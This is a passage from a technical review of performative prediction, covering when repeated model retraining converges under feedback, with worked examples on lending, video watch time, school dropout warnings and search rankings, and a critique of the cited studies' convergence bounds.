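Economists reached this condition by studying models of people who forecast prices from regressions on past data. *Adaptive Learning in Macroeconomics* (Evans and McGough, 2020) reviews these models, starting with the *cobweb* market, where producers must decide how much to supply before they know the price. If they expect a higher price, they supply more, which lowers the actual price. Let b be the change in the actual price per unit of change in the expected price, so b is negative in this market. When producers fit their regressions by least squares, their forecasts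 converge with probability 1 if b < 1, however negative b is, and with probability 0 if b > 1.

A forecaster who averages all past outcomes can settle where one who uses only the latest outcome would diverge, because the newest of t observations gets a weight of only 1/t. Suppose the outcome is again 4 minus three times the forecast. Starting from 0, the averaging forecaster's next forecasts are 4, −2, 2 and 1, and they then stay at 1. Macroeconomists often assume a constant weight on the newest quarter, typically between 0.01 and 0.05. Even at 0.05, forecasts in a loop with one parameter would settle around the stable point for any b between −39 and 1.

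Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009) compared the two signs in laboratory markets, where the average of people's forecasts helped to set the price. Kirchkamp's *Discussion of “Price Stability and Volatility in Markets”* sets out the two pricing rules, which both included a small random term:

price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast)

price = (20/21) × (3 + average forecast)

Both markets have a stable price of 60, and the price moves by 20/21, or about 0.95, for each unit of change in the forecast. If everyone had forecast the last price, both markets would have approached 60 at the same slow rate. Instead, prices converged quickly under the first rule, but under the second they fluctuated widely and departed from 60 for long periods.

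Partial adjustment accounts for much of this difference. If people move their forecasts halfway toward the last price, each round leaves 2% of the error in the first market and 98% in the second. Partial adjustment does not explain the fluctuations, because an error that shrinks by 2% a round should fade slowly. Evans and McGough list trend-chasing, which can turn a slow approach into swings, among the rules that people in such experiments seem to use.

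A summary of a loop with many parameters can easily lose the signs of the effects. The matrix that Mahrous and Di Pietro use contains only their sizes. Suppose one learner refits to 0.6θ₁ + 0.6θ₂ and another to −0.6θ₁ + 0.6θ₂. The spectral radius is 0.85, so the two models' parameters spiral in to zero. Without the minus sign, the spectral radius would be 1.2. Mahrous and Di Pietro accordingly warn that a loop can fail their test without being unstable.

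### Loops with several stable points

A loop can settle from every start and still have no single destination. Suppose that deploying θ produces the outcome 2·tanh(θ), where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and has slope 1 at zero. With the loss ½(y − θ)²,

G(θ) = 2·tanh(θ).

The steepest slope of G is 2, at θ = 0, so ρ = 2. The stable points are 0 and approximately ±1.915. At 0 the local test gives J = 2, so retraining moves away. At the other two, J is about 0.17, so retraining converges quickly once it is near. From a start of 0.1, the models are

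0.1, 0.199, 0.393, 0.749, 1.269, 1.707, 1.873, 1.908, …

and they approach 1.915. Between 0 and 1.915 each refit is higher than the last model but never passes 1.915, and above 1.915 each refit is lower, so every positive start ends there. Every negative start ends at −1.915. A bank that started at exactly 0 would not stay there for long, because the sampling error in its first batch of data would push it to one side.

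The theorem can still be useful here if the bank can rule out some models in advance. If it allows only models with θ of at least 1, the slope of G is at most 0.84, so ρ = 0.84 and there is a unique stable point, 1.915. The bank would still need a reason for this restriction, because the excluded model at −1.915 predicts the outcomes it produces just as well.

Reversing the response, so that the outcome is −2·tanh(θ), does not change ε but leaves only one of the three stable points, 0. Full retraining then ends up alternating between values near 1.915 and −1.915, whereas gradient steps of size under 2/3 converge to 0.

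*Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Dong, Zhang and Ratliff, 2021) includes an example in which a forecast x changes the probability of an event to p(x), where p is a smooth curve that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. Retraining under squared error replaces x with p(x). The forecasts 0 and 1 are both stable and perfectly accurate, since at 0 the event never happens and at 1 it always does. For the curve in the paper, the dividing line between them is at about 23%. Full retraining from a forecast of 25% ends at certainty that the event will happen, and from 20% at certainty that it will not. Accuracy gives an institution no reason to prefer either result, although its customers may care a great deal which one they get.

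The set of starting points that lead to a given stable point is its *region of attraction*. For very small gradient steps, Dong and colleagues prove conditions that identify part of the region around each local minimum of the performative risk. They also define *performative alignment*, a condition on the part of the performative risk's slope that retraining ignores, the part that comes from the shift in the data. Roughly, the condition holds when ignoring that part does not work against the model's descent toward a minimum. A shift of any size can meet this condition if it is in the right direction.

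A bank cannot detect a second stable point from one sequence of models. In the tanh loop, retraining from 1 changes the model by 0.52, then 0.30, 0.08 and 0.01, which looks like ordinary convergence, but starting from −1 would have led to a model almost 4 units away. Wu, Yu and Yin (2026) likewise point out in *Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics* that when AI systems repeatedly revise their own output, shrinking changes in one run do not establish a contraction. They suggest starting from several places and measuring whether the runs get closer together.

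### Estimating the feedback from two updates

On Hardt's video platform, described earlier, the size and sign of the feedback can be read from the retrained models themselves. Write s(x) for the part of video x's average watch time that does not depend on the model, b for the feedback coefficient, and fₜ(x) for the prediction after t retrainings. The next prediction is then exactly

fₜ₊₁(x) = s(x) + b·fₜ(x).

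If b is not 1, the stable prediction is s(x)/(1 − b), and each retraining multiplies the distance to it by b. The earlier condition, that b lie between −1 and 1, is therefore necessary as well as sufficient for convergence from any other starting prediction. Hardt also shows how a penalty on large predictions can counteract a larger b.

The platform fits each video separately, so the mix of videos that people watch does not appear in the recursion. The lender simulated by Gao and colleagues has one parameter for all risk scores, so a change in the mix of borrowers changes the refitted value. But a formula with a few parameters can also be insensitive to the mix if it has the right form. For instance, when average outcomes are exactly linear in the features, the same coefficients of a linear model fit them whatever the mix, provided that the features vary enough to determine those coefficients.

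Subtracting the recursion at one round from the recursion at the next removes s:

fₜ₊₂ − fₜ₊₁ = b(fₜ₊₁ − fₜ).

So b is the ratio of two successive updates. Suppose the platform predicts 5 minutes for a video, then 6 after one retraining and 6.8 after another. The updates are 1 and 0.8, so b = 0.8. Then s = 6 − 0.8 × 5 = 2, and the stable prediction is 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 minutes. It would take eleven retrainings from the initial 5-minute prediction to get within half a minute of that. To get a single b from many videos, Hardt multiplies each video's first update by its second, averages the products, and divides by the average squared first update.

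The calculation also works for loops that diverge, but then it depends heavily on the response being linear. With s = 2 and b = 3, the stable prediction is −1 minute, which no video can have. A response that is linear over the predictions the platform has tried must stop being linear before that point. For yes-or-no outcomes, Hardt gives a version in which the log-odds of the outcome are linear in the model's score and the platform trains with logistic loss. The scores then follow the same recursion, but the probabilities stay between 0 and 1.

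The estimate also assumes that b is the same for every video. If b varies, the platform can take the ratio separately for each video whose prediction moved, but retraining may change the order in which it ranks them. For example, a video with s = 3 and b = 0.2 has a stable prediction of 3.75 minutes, while one with s = 2 and b = 0.6 has a stable prediction of 5 minutes, so the second ranks higher despite its lower s. Hardt's broader claim that retraining recovers the direction of the model-independent signal holds when the feedback is uniform and is much weaker when it is not.

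If the prediction for one video also affects how long people watch another, b becomes a matrix B and one ratio is no longer enough. A linear model with d parameters requires d updates in independent directions, along with the update that follows each. In practice, a single run may not supply enough independent directions, because successive updates tend to line up with the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value.

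Even in the simplest case, the estimate magnifies small errors when b is near 1. If sampling error makes the third prediction 6.85 instead of 6.8, the ratio is 0.85 and the estimated stable prediction is 11.7 minutes instead of 10, so a three-second error in the data shifts the answer by 100 seconds. Retraining once more is an easy check, since the next prediction should be 2 + 0.8 × 6.8 = 7.44.

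Drift is a more serious problem. Suppose there is no feedback, but people watch half a minute more each month for unrelated reasons. The predictions might be 5, 5.5 and 6. Because the two updates are equal, we would estimate b = 1, the value at which no stable point exists. Checking against a further retraining would not reveal the error, because the drift would produce a prediction of 6.5, the same as b = 1 implies. Small drifts also distort the estimates. If the true b is 0.8 and s rises from 2 to 2.1 between the two retrainings, the predictions are 5, 6 and 6.9. The estimated b is 0.9 and the estimated stable prediction is 15 minutes, while the correct value after the rise is 10.5.

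In general, with both s and b allowed to change, the second update is

fₜ₊₂ − fₜ₊₁ = bₜ₊₁(fₜ₊₁ − fₜ) + (bₜ₊₁ − bₜ)fₜ + (sₜ₊₁ − sₜ),

and two updates cannot separate the three terms. Drift does not necessarily make the loop itself unstable. If the size of b always stays below some limit under 1, two platforms that start with different predictions and face the same drift will converge toward each other, although neither may ever settle.

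To separate feedback from drift, the platform needs to compare different models at the same time. If it randomly assigns visitors to two slightly different prediction models in the same month, any outside change affects both groups equally. The difference in watch time divided by the difference in predictions then estimates b. This assumes that one group's predictions don't affect the other group's behavior, which is doubtful if visitors share videos with each other.

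## Predicted and observed convergence in experiments

Most experiments on retraining start from real records and add an invented rule for how the data respond to the model. Because the researchers know this rule exactly, they can calculate the convergence condition, run the retraining loop and compare the result with the prediction. Loops modelled on lending usually converge even when the feedback is much stronger than the conditions allow.

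### The credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues used records of 18,357 borrowers from a public Kaggle dataset, about 45% of whom had defaulted. Each borrower has ten features, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and can change three of them: the share of available credit in use, the number of open credit lines and the number of real estate loans. As in the earlier calculation, a borrower shifts each of these by −ε times its weight in the model. The shift doesn't affect who defaults. The lender fits a logistic regression with a penalty of (γ/2)‖θ‖², where γ = 1000/18,357, or about 0.054. They treated the records as the whole population, so there is no sampling error.

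The researchers' β is at least 2, so the condition εβ/γ < 1 requires ε to be below about 0.027. Of the values they tested, only 0.01 met this condition. For gradient steps, the limit on ε is at most about 0.007 at their step size. None of their values met it, so no run of gradient steps was guaranteed to converge. Full retraining still converged within a few rounds for small values of ε and diverged only for large ones. Gradient steps behaved similarly but converged more slowly. The gradient-step runs that diverged used the largest step size the theorem allows, and might have converged with smaller steps.

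In this simulation, the guarantee applies only when borrowers barely respond to the model. At ε = 0.027, a weight of 1 makes them shift a feature by 0.027 standard deviations. Perdomo and colleagues also tracked the loss round by round at ε = 80, where the same weight would produce a shift of 80 standard deviations.

### Where the slack comes from

A version with one feature shows why the condition is so strict. Suppose the feature has a correlation of about 0.2 with default, and the model has no intercept. As long as predictions stay near ½, the predicted chance of default is about ½ + θx/4, and refitting gives approximately

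G(θ) = (0.1 + 0.05εθ) / (0.304 + 0.25ε²θ²).

The 0.1 is the covariance between the feature and default, and the 0.05 is the difference between 0.5 and the default rate of 0.45. The 0.304 is the curvature of the loss, with 0.25 from the data and 0.054 from the penalty. The ε² term appears because the borrowers' shift moves the mean of the feature away from 0.

| ε | ρ | Derivative of G at the stable point | Borrowers' shift, in standard deviations |
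|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 37 | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 184 | −0.71 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 367 | −0.96 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 734 | −1.11 | 2.5 |

Retraining stops converging at an ε of about 11, where ρ is above 400. That value depends on the assumed correlation and isn't a prediction for the ten-feature simulation.

For small ε, ρ is roughly 220 times the derivative, and we can split this factor into three parts:

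- **Curvature, about 5.6.** The theorem credits the loss only with the penalty's 0.054, because the logistic loss can be almost flat at extreme predictions. The actual curvature is 0.304.
- **The smoothness constant, 2.** The gradient of the loss contains the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is at most 1 in size. Perdomo and colleagues add the two instead of subtracting them, which gives 2. Their figure also leaves out the change in the prediction itself when a feature changes, but near a prediction of ½ this has little effect on the average for small ε.
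- **Direction, about 20.** All borrowers shift the same way. This lowers the gradient for those who repay and raises it for those who default, so the average changes by only 0.05 per unit of shift, when it could change by 1.

In the full simulation, the researchers' β also covers smoothness in the parameters, which the proof does not require. With ten scaled features, this raises β to about 2.55 and lowers the limit on ε from 0.027 to 0.021.

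As ε grows, the derivative turns negative and retraining overshoots. Perdomo and colleagues observed this in a run with two features, where the models oscillated at a large ε. At a small ε, the models converged to a point near the performative optimum.

With an unpenalized intercept, exact retraining would settle after two rounds at any ε. Every borrower shifts by the same amount, so the response adds the same constant to everyone's score, and the intercept can cancel it. The other weights then come out the same at every refit. The loss that Perdomo and colleagues give has no such intercept. Convergence at a large ε can therefore depend on this modeling choice, even if borrowers respond in the same way.

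### Neural networks and resampled applicants

Mofakhami and colleagues used the same credit data with a two-layer neural network and the resample-if-rejected response, in which the bank rejects an applicant with probability f(x) + δ. A rejected applicant replaces only the features that can be gamed, taking the values of another person chosen at random, and the outcome stays the same. They tested four values of δ against the condition for networks of fixed size, which requires 2(1 − δ)/δ to be below 1.

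| δ | 2(1 − δ)/δ | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.22 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 3 | No |
| 0.1 | 18 | No |

Retraining converged at 0.9 and 0.7, as the theory predicts, for networks of several sizes. The theory makes no prediction for 0.4 and 0.1, so no result at those values could have contradicted it.

As δ falls, the condition tightens much faster than the feedback grows. The constant δ raises everyone's chance of rejection equally, whatever the model, so it creates no feedback itself. It matters because it limits predictions to the range from 0 to 1 − δ. When δ falls from 0.9 to 0.1, that range grows ninefold, while 2(1 − δ)/δ grows 81-fold.

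A small example at δ = 0.1 suggests how much room this leaves. Suppose there is one feature with two equally common values, and the default rates are 60% and 20%. A default counts as 0.9, so the best predictions before any feedback are 0.54 and 0.18. Starting from those, retraining gives

(0.54, 0.18), (0.479, 0.278), (0.464, 0.275), (0.466, 0.273),

and after that neither prediction moves by as much as 0.001. A model that can predict any pair of values needs (1 − δ)/δ to be below 1, and here it is 9. The condition allows for a deployment that leaves only a tenth as many applicants of some kind. In this example neither group ever shrinks by more than 18%.

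Khorsandi and colleagues compared plain retraining with averaging over past datasets, running each method 500 times with the same response. They measured how much a model's average loss changes when the data from its own deployment replace the data from the previous deployment. Averaging two datasets nearly halved this change in the early rounds, and the change was still smaller after 50 rounds. The change is zero at a stable point, but it can also be zero elsewhere, because two different populations can give a model the same average loss. The comparison varies the method but not the strength of the feedback, so it provides little information about how strong the feedback must be for retraining to fail.

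Khorsandi and colleagues also ran a problem designed to converge slowly, with ε = 2.49, β = 1 and γ = 5, so that ρ = 0.498. In the construction behind their proof, each refit moves part of the error to a parameter that was previously unaffected. With many parameters, all starting at zero, plain retraining leaves about 41% of the error after the first round. The next two rounds leave 45% and 47% of the error remaining from the round before, and this percentage keeps rising toward ρ. The bound is therefore nearly exact for a problem built to attain it, though it can be off by a factor of hundreds for something like a credit model.

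### Bounds for a specific model

Gao and colleagues needed a usable contraction factor because their confidence regions for the stable point allow for the distance that retraining still has to cover. For the lender with mild feedback, described earlier, they used εβ/γ. For three other loops, they differentiated each model's retraining map and bounded the derivative over all parameters.

One of the three is the same lender with a response 80 times as steep. Another uses records from a study of an intervention that encourages students to see ability as something they can develop. Students with low predicted achievement are more likely to receive the intervention, and a neural network fitted to the study's data supplies their results. In the third loop, a router sends questions to a fast or a slow mode of a language model. It draws five answers to each question and learns to predict which mode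 gave the best one.

Because the researchers built the loops, they could also calculate the derivative near the stable point. The table compares this derivative with the bounds. It also shows how many retrainings are needed to guarantee a distance below 0.001 from the stable point, and how many would be enough if the derivative near the stable point applied from the start.

| Loop | ρ | Bound on the derivative | Derivative near the stable point | Rounds, by the bound used | Rounds, at the actual derivative |
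|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender, mild feedback | 0.183 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 6 | 2 |
| Lender, strong feedback | 14.7 | 0.633 | 0.572 | 20 | 16 |
| Students | – | 0.76 | 0.131 | 24 | 4 |
| Router | – | 0.85 | 0.066 | 55 | 4 |

Two entries, the ρ of 14.7 and the derivative bound of 0.008, come from scaling the researchers' constants by the factor of 80 between the two lenders. For the lender with strong feedback, the general theorem does not guarantee convergence, but the direct calculation proves it and comes within about 11% of the actual derivative.

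In the mild version, ρ is 23 times the derivative, but the reasons differ from those in the credit simulation. Curvature accounts for a factor of only about 1.1, because the penalty supplies 1 of the total curvature of 1.10. A factor of about two comes from the estimate of ε, which treats every borrower who moves as crossing the full width of the data space. The remaining factor of about ten comes from most movements changing the gradient by much less than β per unit of distance, and from some of the changes canceling.

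Taking the worst case over all pairs of models barely loosens the bound here, because the stable point lies where the response is steepest. In the strong version, the share of risky borrowers rises sharply around θ = 0.05, and every refit gives a θ between about 0.04 and 0.07, whatever the mix of borrowers. If the sharp rise were at θ = 0.3 instead, ρ would still be 14.7 and the bound on the derivative would still be about 0.63, since both are worst cases over all models. But every refit would land where the response is flat, so retraining would settle almost at once.

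The bound for the students allows for an intervention that turns certain failure into certain success, but a uniform effect of about 20 percentage points would produce roughly the derivative that Gao and colleagues found. The bound for the router gives every question a training weight of 1, but the actual weight depends on the difference in quality between the best fast answer and the best slow one. Even when one is correct and the other is wrong, the weight is only about 0.55, and it is 0 when they tie.

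### When the experimenter chooses the response

Simulations can show which constants are loose, but a bank cannot use them to learn how its own borrowers will respond, because that response is an input to the simulation.

The credit simulation takes only the borrowers' starting features and outcomes from real records. Perdomo and colleagues assumed that borrowers know the weights, face identical costs and respond in full before the next refit. Some of these assumptions affect convergence. For example, if costs differed, borrowers would shift their features by different amounts, and a free intercept could no longer cancel the response.

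The student simulation has a better empirical basis, since its outcomes come from a network fitted to data on students who did and did not receive the intervention. But the researchers chose how sharply the offer of support depends on the prediction, and the student data cannot determine how a school would allocate support. Doubling that steepness would raise the bound from 0.76 to about 1.5, and would probably nearly double the actual derivative from 0.13.

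Agreement between a simulation and a theorem is also limited evidence, because retraining has to converge if the simulated response meets the theorem's premises. A failure to converge would point to an error in the code or the proof. Runs outside the condition are informative because the theorem doesn't determine whether they converge.

### Estimating contraction from successive deployments

A bank that does not know its borrowers' response can still look at how its models change. If retraining is a contraction, the updates should shrink. Wu and colleagues fitted a curve to such updates for a language model that repeatedly revised an abstract. The size of the change in round t was about

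0.0585·e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070.

The first term falls to 40% of its previous value each round, which gives an estimated contraction factor of 0.40. The constant reflects new randomness in each revision. After three rounds the first term is only about half the constant, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the first few revisions.

Wu and colleagues report similar signs of saturation in two other systems, but this evidence is weaker. One system is value iteration, a reinforcement learning method that contracts by construction because it discounts future rewards. The other is Bayesian optimization, which searches for the best input to an unknown function. For Bayesian optimization, they tracked the average uncertainty multiplied by an exploration weight. The algorithm reduces that weight on a fixed schedule proportional to 1/√t, so the product would fall even if the uncertainty never changed.

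Random error causes a worse problem once a loop has settled. Suppose a bank's model has one parameter and follows

θₜ₊₁ = c + aθₜ + noise.

Early on, while updates are large compared with the noise, the ratio of each update to the one before it is roughly a. After the loop settles, the updates are mostly noise, and a random rise tends to be followed by a fall. The average ratio over many rounds then approaches −(1 − a)/2. With a = 0.8, this is −0.1, which looks like weak, self-defeating feedback even though the feedback is strong and self-fulfilling.

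Regressing each model's parameter on the previous one avoids this error but needs a long record. With 24 monthly retrainings and a true a of 0.8, the standard error is about 0.12 and the estimate is too low by about 0.14 on average. A bank would typically get about 0.66 and conclude that its loop settles faster than it does. Any drift in the economy would bias the estimate further.

Deploying two models, θ and θ′, to randomly assigned groups is more reliable, as in the earlier video example. If the bank refits separately on each group, the ratio

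‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ / ‖θ − θ′‖

is the quantity that ρ bounds, measured for a single pair of models. As an example of the precision to expect, the mild lender's refits on 2,000 borrowers have a standard error of about 0.0066. With two models 0.1 apart and 2,000 borrowers each, the ratio would have a standard error of about 0.09. That is precise enough to rule out a value near 1, though far too imprecise to measure the true value of 0.008.

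Gao and colleagues' method, which deploys slightly altered models, has a similar limitation. For the mild lender, its typical error was 0.006, almost as large as the derivative itself. For the strong lender, the error was 0.033 on a derivative of 0.572, but each estimate used 100,000 additional records from the current model and another 100,000 from an altered one. The researchers also gave the method a family of formulas that contained the true response. Both estimates are accurate enough to show that the derivative is below 1, the condition that matters for convergence near the stable point.

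When a model has many parameters, comparing one pair of models tests only one direction of parameter change. A sensible first choice is the direction in which the bank's recent models have been moving, because errors that shrink slowly tend to dominate later updates. As with Gao and colleagues' altered models, the gap between θ and θ′ should be neither tiny nor very large. The size of the bank's usual changes is a good guide.

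## Strategic responses and decision cut-offs in real populations

How people respond to a model depends on what a better score gets them. A bank that sets interest rates by score rewards every small improvement, so people tend to respond gradually. If the bank only approves or refuses loans, it rewards people for reaching a cut-off, which can make them change their behavior abruptly.

### Gradual rewards

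If changing a feature by d units costs an applicant ½cd², the applicant shifts the feature in proportion to its weight in the score. This is the response x − εθ derived earlier, with ε = 1/c. If c differs between features, ε is 1/c for the feature with the smallest c. Some people may also be able to change more easily than others, but a few very responsive people raise ε only slightly because the Wasserstein distance averages over the population.

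*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) measured these costs in a field experiment in Kenya. The 1,557 participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. Each week the app offered them a payment rule, such as 3 shillings for every text message they sent in the evening. The researchers varied the rate at random, and sometimes made it a penalty, to see how much each behavior changed in response. The last column of the table gives 1/c, the number of extra actions per week that a typical participant would take for a reward of one US cent per action.

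| Behavior | Cost, c | Extra actions per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Text messages sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Times the phone is plugged in to charge | 9.39 | 0.1 |

On these figures, people respond about 14 times as strongly to a lender that scores them on text messages as to one that scores them on calls made. Leaving out features that people can easily change is therefore a direct way to lower ε. Some behaviors hardly changed. For the share of time spent near the research office, the estimate of c was 184 billion, which means the researchers found no measurable response.

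The fitted model predicts that such responses do limited damage to accuracy. Telling participants the formula of an ordinary rule for predicting income would raise the rule's typical error from $3.57 to $3.88, or about 9%. For a rule predicting performance on an intelligence test, the increase would be 0.3%. But the model assumes that responses are proportional to the weights, so these estimates can't show whether real responses are smooth.

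### Jumps at a cut-off

With a pass/fail decision, an applicant benefits from moving only if they reach the cut-off, and going past it adds nothing. Suppose passing is worth v and moving d units costs ½cd². An applicant who is d units short then moves exactly to the cut-off if ½cd² ≤ v and otherwise stays put, so no one moves farther than √(2v/c). *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) shows that this pattern doesn't depend on the quadratic cost. It also holds when costs differ between people, because a person's cost affects whether they move but not where they move to.

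For example, suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the cut-off is 60, and people will raise their scores by at most 10 points to reach it. Everyone between 50 and 60 moves to exactly 60, which creates a spike containing 10% of applicants and leaves an empty stretch below it. If the bank raises the cut-off to 61, most of the people in the spike move up one more point, but those who started between 50 and 51 return to their original scores, a drop of nine to ten points.

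The Wasserstein distance between the two populations is only 0.19 points, because few people drop back and the rest move very little. The sensitivity to the cut-off is therefore about 0.2, even though individuals jump. Under total variation distance, no finite sensitivity exists, because raising the cut-off however slightly moves the whole spike to a new score and makes the distance at least 0.10.

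The Wasserstein sensitivity also becomes infinite if many people start from the same score. Suppose a tenth of applicants have a score of exactly 50, and they all move up 10 points if the cut-off is 60 but stay where they are if it is 60.01. The average shift then differs by about one point for a change of 0.01 in the cut-off, which is a ratio of about 100. Smaller changes above 60 give larger ratios.

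Retraining can fail even when the sensitivity is 0.2. Jagadeesan and colleagues consider a lender that chooses the cut-off with the fewest errors on the latest data. Changing a score does not change whether the applicant will repay. Suppose that in the evenly spread population, the chance of repayment rises steadily with the original score and passes one half at 50, and that 1% of applicants never change their scores.

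When the cut-off is 50, the spike consists of people who started between 40 and 50, most of whom would default. The lender raises the cut-off slightly to exclude them, the spike moves to the new cut-off, and the lender raises it again. As the cut-off rises, the spike contains more people who would repay, so excluding it gains less. The only people left in the gap below the spike are those who never change their scores, and the ones above 50 are mostly good borrowers. Just before the cut-off reaches 55, accepting these borrowers becomes worth more than excluding the spike, so the lender drops the cut-off back to 50 and starts raising it again.

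If everyone responded strategically, the gap would be empty and 55 would be stable. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that no stable point exists if a randomly chosen share of the population, however small, is non-strategic and everyone else is strategic. The cut-off swings most when that share is tiny. In the example, it climbs to nearly 55 if 1% of applicants never change their scores, and to about 54.1 if half of them never do.

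The problem here is the loss, which counts errors. It is neither convex nor smooth, so the convergence theorem would not apply even at a very low sensitivity. A lender could instead fit repayment probabilities with a smooth, strongly convex loss and use the cut-off only to decide approvals. The usual ratio ρ then applies again, with an ε that includes how far a change in the parameters moves people's scores relative to the cut-off.

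### Imperfect information

People rarely know a cut-off exactly or control their scores perfectly. Jagadeesan and colleagues model this by letting each person respond to the true cut-off plus a random error with standard deviation σ. Some people then stop short of the true cut-off, and others overshoot it.

The noise limits how much the population can change. A person's response depends only on the cut-off they perceive. Moving the true cut-off by h moves the bell curve of perceived cut-offs by h. The old and new curves differ by at most h/(2σ) in total variation, and so do the two populations of responses. If nobody changes their score by more than 10 points, the Wasserstein distance between the populations is at most 10h/(2σ). With σ = 5, the sensitivity is therefore at most 1, whatever the original scores.

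In the earlier example, a tenth of applicants have a score of exactly 50. When σ = 5 and the cut-off is 60, about 48% of them raise their scores. Moving the cut-off to 60.01 lowers that share by less than a tenth of a percentage point, whereas without noise it would fall from 100% to zero.

For the lender that counts errors, this smoothness guarantees at least a locally stable cut-off, and in a simulation by Jagadeesan and colleagues the noise reduced the large swings. They also note that retraining with a smooth, strongly convex loss then converges by the earlier theorem. However, the theorem requires ρ to be below 1, and noise makes ε finite but not necessarily small enough for that. Noise also doesn't reduce the response to gradual rewards. A person who misreads θ by η moves to x − ε(θ + η), which still shifts by ε for each unit of change in θ.

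Real score distributions often lack the spike and gap that perfect responses would create. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that credit scores from 2003 show no visible break at 620, a common cut-off for prime-rate loans. Restaurant ratings on Yelp show no significant break where the site rounds to the next half star, although restaurants can post fake reviews to reach it. New York's high school exit exams did have a spike, because teachers raised scores just short of passing. The spike disappeared after the state changed its grading procedures in 2012. The teachers knew the cut-off and controlled the score, as the model of perfect responses requires.

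A smooth distribution doesn't mean ε is small, or even that people respond. The credit scores would look the same whether borrowers tried hard with poor information or didn't try at all. Measuring ε requires seeing how the distribution changes when the cut-off moves.

Jagadeesan and colleagues also cite the Kenyan experiment, where responses varied widely even when participants saw the formula. This is good evidence of noise, but little evidence of how people respond to cut-offs. Payments rose gradually with the score, up to a cap of 1,000 shillings, so participants had no pass mark to aim for.

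The researchers in Kenya also estimated costs by asking people hypothetical questions, as a lender might. Among the seven behaviors in their final rules, the highest cost was only 1.5 times the lowest according to the survey, but about 100 times the lowest according to the experiment. The survey was still useful. When participants can see the income rule, the fitted model predicts an error of $3.64 for a rule that uses the survey costs, compared with $3.88 for an ordinary rule and $3.59 for one that uses the measured costs.

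### Institutions that intervene at a cut-off

The institution can also cause jumps, as when a school tutors every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off. Noise in how people perceive the cut-off doesn't smooth out this jump in treatment, because the school applies the cut-off exactly.

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System gave schools each middle-school student's predicted chance of graduating on time and a label of low, moderate or high risk. The state recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first, but it did not prescribe how to act on the scores or systematically record what schools did (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025). In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) compared students whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-offs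 between labels.

| Change of label | Change in graduation rate | 95% confidence interval | Students near the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |

Both estimates suggest self-defeating feedback, in which a warning of dropout makes dropout less likely, but neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. The study measured the effect of the label, and schools that did not act on the labels would pull that effect toward zero. A system that guaranteed tutoring to every high-risk student might produce a larger jump.

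Farina and Perdomo, in their paper on online algorithms, cite this study for a discontinuous jump and write that the chance of graduating is much smaller above the cut-off than below it. The study's estimates don't support "much smaller". Read literally, the inequality also compares all students above the cut-off with all those below, but it can only be about students right at the cut-off. Overall, students above the cut-off graduated more often, with about 97% of low-risk students graduating on time, compared with fewer than 70% of high-risk students.

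The same study gives a rough value for the sensitivity. The moderate label covers a band of scores about 0.06 wide and about 6% of students, or roughly 1% of students for every 0.01 of score. If a new model lowered every predicted chance of graduating by 0.01, about 1% of students would go from low to moderate risk, and another 1% from moderate to high. By the point estimates, the graduation rate would rise by

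0.01 × 2.2 + 0.01 × 4.8 = 0.07 percentage points.

Dividing by the one-point change in predictions gives a ratio of 0.07. Even with both effects at the top of their confidence intervals, the ratio would be about 0.19. If the same ratio held for a single forecast under squared error, where ρ equals ε, retraining would settle in a few rounds. The calculation covers only a uniform change in scores. It also assumes that few students share the same score, which seems reasonable for a model with over 40 features.

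### Search rankings

Evidence from online search shows a much stronger response. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results before users saw them. They collected 45,625 usable clicks from 85 people over five months, nearly all on Google. Swapping the top two results cut the click rate of the original first result from 43% to 24%. Moving it to third place reduced its clicks by more than half. The researchers recruited the participants personally, so the sample may be unrepresentative, but the European Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place demotion in the United Kingdom.

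In every order they tested, the result at the top got the most clicks on average. The researchers conclude that all these rankings are close to stable. A search engine that treated raw clicks as a measure of relevance could therefore keep whatever order it started with, much like the loops with several stable points described earlier. Relevance still affected clicks, because Google's first choice got more clicks in first place than other results did when they were placed there.

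The experiment swapped whole results and did not vary a ranking model's parameters, so it shows that users respond strongly to a change of order, but not whether a tiny change in the model causes a jump in total clicks. That depends on how many searches have nearly tied results. If a small update swapped the top two results on 1% of searches, the average click rate of the results that had been first would fall by only about 0.19 percentage points.

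### Whether the usual conditions are false

The usual restrictions on a model's influence on the data are that it is weak and that it varies smoothly with the model. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call these restrictions "patently false in practice" and cite the Wisconsin and search studies. It makes sense to judge the two restrictions separately.

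Neither study supports so strong a statement about smoothness. As explained earlier, acting on a cut-off need not make the distribution map jump unless many people share the same score, and the Wisconsin estimates are consistent with a small, smooth effect on the population. Smoothness is more doubtful where scores are coarse, as in a hospital that treats everyone with at least three of five risk factors. Neither study examines how common such systems are.

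The case against weak influence is stronger. Search users respond strongly to ranking, and the convergence condition can be very strict even where people respond little. In the credit simulation described earlier, it required ε to be below about 0.027. Many real systems probably violate it. But some responses measured in the field are small. In the Mexican credit card experiment, cutting interest rates by 30 percentage points lowered default by 2.5 percentage points, or about 0.08 per point. A bank with borrowers like these could fail the formal condition and still see its model settle quickly.

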